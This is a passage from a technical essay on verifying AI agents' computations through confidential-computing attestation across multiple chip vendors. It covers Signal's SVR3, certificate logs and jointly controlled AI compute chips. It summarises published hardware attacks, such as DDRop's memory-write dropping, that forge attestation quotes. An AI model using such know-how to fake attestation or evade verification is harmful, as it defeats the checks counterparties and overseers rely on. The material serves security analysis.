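The shared flaw removes most of the benefit. Suppose A loses by acting on a false answer, such as by paying for work that B never did. With the payoffs used earlier (3 if the deal succeeds, 1 with no deal), A can risk a loss of about 97 with one vendor and about 250,000 with three independent vendors. With the shared flaw, these figures fall to about 64 and 197. Adding a fourth vendor would barely help, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would halve A's risk.

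Requiring all three to agree also lets any one vendor stop the deal by withholding a certificate. A majority rule avoids this but makes A about 150 times more likely to be fooled if the failures are independent.

The copies running on different vendors' chips have to give the same answer. This is easy to arrange for a payment calculation but harder for a language model, because different chips round numbers differently and the wording of an answer can change. The companies could instead compare the copies' decisions, such as whether each one accepted an offer.

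A's verifier also needs code to check three kinds of quote, and that extra code could contain bugs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose that the machine being checked supply the checking code along with its quote. The verifier runs that code in a sandbox and reports its hash. A has to compare the hash with a known-good value, because B could otherwise send code that approves everything. The sandbox prevents a bug in one platform's code from corrupting the checks on the others. On AMD quotes, the method added less than 3 milliseconds when the verifier's processor accelerated the cryptography.

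### Why extra copies endanger secrets

Extra machines make a false answer less likely to pass, but they make a leak more likely. If each machine receives A's trade secrets, a failure at any one of them is enough:

at least one fails = 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

That is almost three times the risk with one vendor, and the shared flaw raises it to about 0.068. A company that could lose 100 units should refuse if the risk is above 0.019. To protect a secret with several vendors, A has to split it so that no single machine holds all of it.

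Signal, the encrypted messaging app, built a system that relies on hardware from several vendors. Its users' keys are stored on their phones, so someone who loses a phone needs a backup of the key, protected by a PIN. If the backup had only ordinary encryption, anyone who obtained it could try every short PIN within moments. Many services use secure hardware to limit the number of guesses, but if they use only one type, breaking it could expose a great many users.

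Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe Signal's answer, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3). It runs on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and Nitro in Amazon's:

1. The phone checks the attestation of all three services, and each service generates a random key for that user.
2. The phone sends each service the PIN in disguised form. The service applies its key and returns a result without learning the PIN or the result.
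3. The phone combines the three results to lock the user's secret. To recover it later, a new phone repeats the exchange with the same PIN.
4. Each service counts how often it has used the key and deletes it after a fixed number of uses.

An attacker who breaks two of the services still needs the third, which allows only a few guesses. In general, if there are n services, the system tolerates t broken ones and each service allows u uses, then

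guesses ≤ nu / (t + 1), rounded down

With n = 3, t = 2 and u = 10, an attacker gets 10 guesses. If any two services were enough to recover the secret (t = 1), the attacker would get 15. Someone who broke all three could try PINs without limit.

Connell and colleagues put the cost of the servers at $0.0025 per user per year, and recovery takes 365 milliseconds. The main drawback is lower availability, because recovery needs all three services. Signal says on its project page that it would rather discard every secret than leak one. Most users would lose nothing if a service failed, because their phones still have the key and can make a new backup.

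SVR3 may no longer be in use. Signal had rolled out part of it to millions of users by mid-2024 and added support for the production version to its software library that year. But in January 2025 Signal removed a "deprecated" SVR3 field from its server code. In its library releases from later that year, Signal lists new machines for SVR2, the predecessor that runs on Intel SGX alone, and does not mention SVR3. Signal does not seem to have announced a withdrawal or given a reason.

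A could protect the key to its data with a similar scheme, but not the deal itself. SVR3's services only perform a small calculation on a disguised number, whereas B's program has to read A's data. Methods exist for computing on split or encrypted data, but Thijsman and colleagues report that they are several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. One such method, fully homomorphic encryption, is impractical for any job that would normally take more than a few milliseconds. A can therefore rely on several vendors to keep its data locked until the deal begins, but must then trust the one machine that unlocks it.

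### How independent the vendors are

The 0.01 figure for a shared flaw was an illustration. It is much too low for servers in B's own building, because attacks on a server's memory have repeatedly worked against both Intel and AMD.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory and drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159, and someone who already controls the server's software needs only a brief visit to install the board. The attack works against Intel TDX, the server version of Intel SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP.

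On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted program, and obtained a valid quote. B's company could do the same to A with a genuine, fully patched chip, without extracting any key. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited. Both vendors again treated the physical attack as out of scope, and no simple software patch can fix it.

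The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to tamper with DDR5, the memory in current servers. Battering RAM tampered with the older DDR4 and broke both SGX and SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on both attacks, announced that Intel and AMD would publish advisories on Battering RAM on the same day. Counting TEE.fail, which only observed memory traffic, three memory attacks affected both vendors within a year.

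DDRop and Battering RAM exploit the same design choice: Intel and AMD processors encrypt the memory of large cloud machines but do not check that the data they read back is the latest version. Intel's first SGX chips did check this, but only for a small protected area of memory.

Connell and colleagues, who designed SVR3, anticipated that an attacker might restore old memory to turn back the counter and get more guesses. Each service therefore keeps its records on several machines, and an attacker has to turn back at least three of them in one cloud. But the designers assumed that an attacker could restore only whole pages of memory. DDRop discards individual writes, so the defence may be weaker than they intended.

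Flaws in firmware and chip logic are more often specific to one vendor. Fabricked affected only AMD, and so does XCA's *Mior* (2026), a newer attack from the same project. Both attacks change the routes inside the processor, need no physical access and allow forged quotes. Mior redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. A second vendor would have protected A from false answers in both cases.

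If B's agent runs a language model on NVIDIA GPUs, all three copies depend on NVIDIA. They share its 0.02 chance of failure, so even with three processor vendors, A's risk stays at about 0.02. In a server with an Intel processor, a failure at either Intel or NVIDIA is enough to undermine attestation, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04.

The vendors also share a legal dependency, because Intel, AMD and AWS are all American and one government could order all three to cooperate. Adding a vendor from a rival country would help guard against false answers. Suppose an American and a Chinese agent each run on both an AMD chip and Huawei Cloud's enclaves, and each accepts the other's answer only if the other's two copies match. Each government might compel its own country's vendor but not the other, so neither could forge both quotes. Secrets would be less safe, however,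 because each side would be putting its data on a machine whose maker answers to the other's government.

Where the machines are may matter more than who made them. If B's company owns all three, it can take its time attacking their memory. But an attacker needs an insider or a court order at each site if the machines are in three guarded data centres run by different companies, as SVR3's were.

### Checking on a vendor

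A's company could keep one vendor and make that vendor's cheating easier to detect. Websites have had a system for this since the DigiNotar break-in. Certification authorities enter new certificates in public logs that anyone can read, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The main browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, and a site's owner can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

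A chip vendor could log its device certificates in the same way. If NVIDIA kept only public keys and certified a new key to impersonate B's GPU, the log would show two certificates for one chip. A certificate for an invented chip would be harder to spot, because no outsider has a complete list of real chips. The log would not expose a vendor that signs with its copy of a device secret, because that forgery uses the genuine certificate. It would therefore help least with AMD and with the Intel chips whose keys Intel can calculate. No chip vendor seems to run such a log.

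Firmware could also go into a public log, as Apple already does with the measurements of the software for Private Cloud Compute, its protected cloud for AI requests. A log would expose a special build of Intel's TDX Module because the quote contains the module's hash, but it would reveal less about AMD's firmware.

Registries and owners' statements address a different risk, that a genuine chip might be in the wrong hands. The Proof of Cloud alliance, which sends people to inspect machines, has begun to fill its register. According to zkVerify (2025), one of its members, the alliance attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb in its first joint session, and several members checked the same results. Intel's scheme of signed owner's statements takes less work because nobody has to travel.

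Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that such evidence describes a single moment. A dishonest operator could carry a listed machine out of the building, and its statements would remain valid until they expired or the operator updated its records. The evidence also places no new constraint on the vendor, because a vendor that can sign as B's machine can put that machine's identity in the forged quote.

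*Proof of Cloud* proposes a stricter method that adds a second root on the same server. The infrastructure's owner vouches for the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which also measures what the machine has started. A's verifier checks that the TPM's measurements match those in Intel's quote. Because there is still only one copy of the program, A's data is no more exposed than before. If Intel's root and the owner's each had an independent 0.02 chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.0004.

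That estimate is probably too optimistic. If B's company rents a whole physical server, the method depends on another Intel technology to show that the software beneath the virtual machine is trustworthy. The method also doesn't protect against a processor flaw that lets B's company read the data directly.

| Check | Invented chip | Forgery with a copied device secret | Real chip in the wrong place | Status in late 2026 |
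|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of device certificates | Partly | No | No | No vendor seems to have one |
| Register of inspected machines | Yes | No | Until somebody moves it | Early use |
| Owner's signed statement | Yes | No | Until somebody moves it | Draft specification, with a tool from Intel |
| Second root from the operator | Yes | Harder, because the TPM must match | Yes, if the operator is honest | Research design |

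An operator's signature helps only if the relying party also checks the vendor's. Microsoft's attestation service checks the hardware evidence and issues its own token. A company that checked only the token would be trusting Microsoft instead of the chip vendor. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2025) warn that the trust behind attestation in public clouds often differs from what users might expect.

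### Open designs

Outsiders cannot fully examine the security components in most chips. Several projects publish their designs so that anyone can look for mistakes or back doors:

- *OpenTitan*, led by the non-profit company lowRISC with Google and other partners, is a design for a separate security chip. The chip maker Nuvoton has manufactured it.
- *Caliptra*, the design AMD has announced for the EPYC 9006 series, began as a joint project of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Besides holding a chip's first keys, it measures the first firmware.
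- *Keystone*, from the University of California, Berkeley, is software for building TEEs on processors that use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement. It is mainly a research tool, and no large server vendor seems to sell a product based on it.

These designs cost little to adopt because vendors pay no licence fee, but each covers only part of the problem. Caliptra would not show A whether the rest of an AMD processor is sound. A published design also does not prove that the factory followed it, so A would have to rely on inspectors taking sample chips apart.

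An open design also does not determine who keeps the keys. Caliptra partly addresses this by letting the chip's owner add its own random secret after delivery. The chip combines it with the factory's secret to make a second device key, which the vendor cannot calculate alone. To impersonate B's chip, AMD would then have to certify a different second key, which A could notice if A had saved the real one. This does not protect A if B's company, which chose the extra secret, is working with AMD. AMD does not seem to have said whether SEV-SNP quotes will use this feature.

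Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach look further ahead to "Trustless TEEs", which would reduce the manufacturer's role. The chip would derive its root key from tiny random differences that arise during manufacture, so the factory would never have a key to copy, although someone would still have to certify the key. Outsiders could check the hardware and software. They contrast this with Apple, which controls its own servers from manufacture to operation but does not let outsiders verify the hardware independently.

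### Chips under joint control

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a chip that rival states could control together. Each AI chip would go into a sealed enclosure with a second, open-source chip, the guarantee processor, and all data entering or leaving would pass through this processor. It would sign statements about what the AI chip had done, and could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. If anybody tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets, including the signing key.

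The enclosure would also contain the AI chip's memory, so nobody could insert a board like DDRop's without breaking the seal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which the guarantee processor sits directly on the AI chip's data connections. The verifying state would then not have to trust the AI chip's internal workings, so it would depend much less on NVIDIA.

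Under a jointly controlled root, new firmware would need approval from a set number of parties named in advance, which could be a group of states. If two rivals share control and either can approve firmware alone, either can cheat. Requiring both to approve it stops either from cheating alone, but lets each block every security fix. With a neutral third state and a rule of two out of three, no state can cheat or block fixes alone, but each rival has to worry that the neutral state will side with the other.

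Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months, which would make the power to block matter even more. If updates needed both rivals' approval, either could shut down all of the other's chips by refusing to sign, though its own would stop too. The states could lengthen the interval or agree in advance on work that the chips would always allow, but then a dangerous flaw could stay unpatched for longer.

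Joint approval of firmware covers only one of the four controls. If the manufacturer alone certified device keys, it could still certify a key that was never in a chip, so the states would need to sign the certificates jointly too. They would also have to watch the factories. Petrie and colleagues accept that the supply chain must satisfy every party, and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

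Petrie and Aarne give no firm price, but they guess that developers would accept an extra 1 to 2 per cent on the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with support from top leadership. They estimate that building the system into all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop mattering for the most advanced AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If a manufacturer began at the start of 2027, the changeover would come between late 2030 and late 2034.

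Adding the guarantee processor to existing chips would be faster, perhaps by replacing their network cards, and might not need NVIDIA's help. But an attacker could detach an added part more easily. No complete version of either design seems to exist.

How strong an enclosure A needs depends on what it is giving away. Petrie and Aarne consider visible marks of tampering enough for checking what a state has already done, because inspectors would find them later. Discovering the tampering later would be too late to protect A's trade secrets, so B's chip would have to erase its keys as soon as somebody opened it.

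Two companies could hardly commission such a chip for one deal, but they could use one that states had already paid for. They would then rely on the governments that approve its firmware. A company whose own government was not among them would be relying on foreign states instead of an American vendor.
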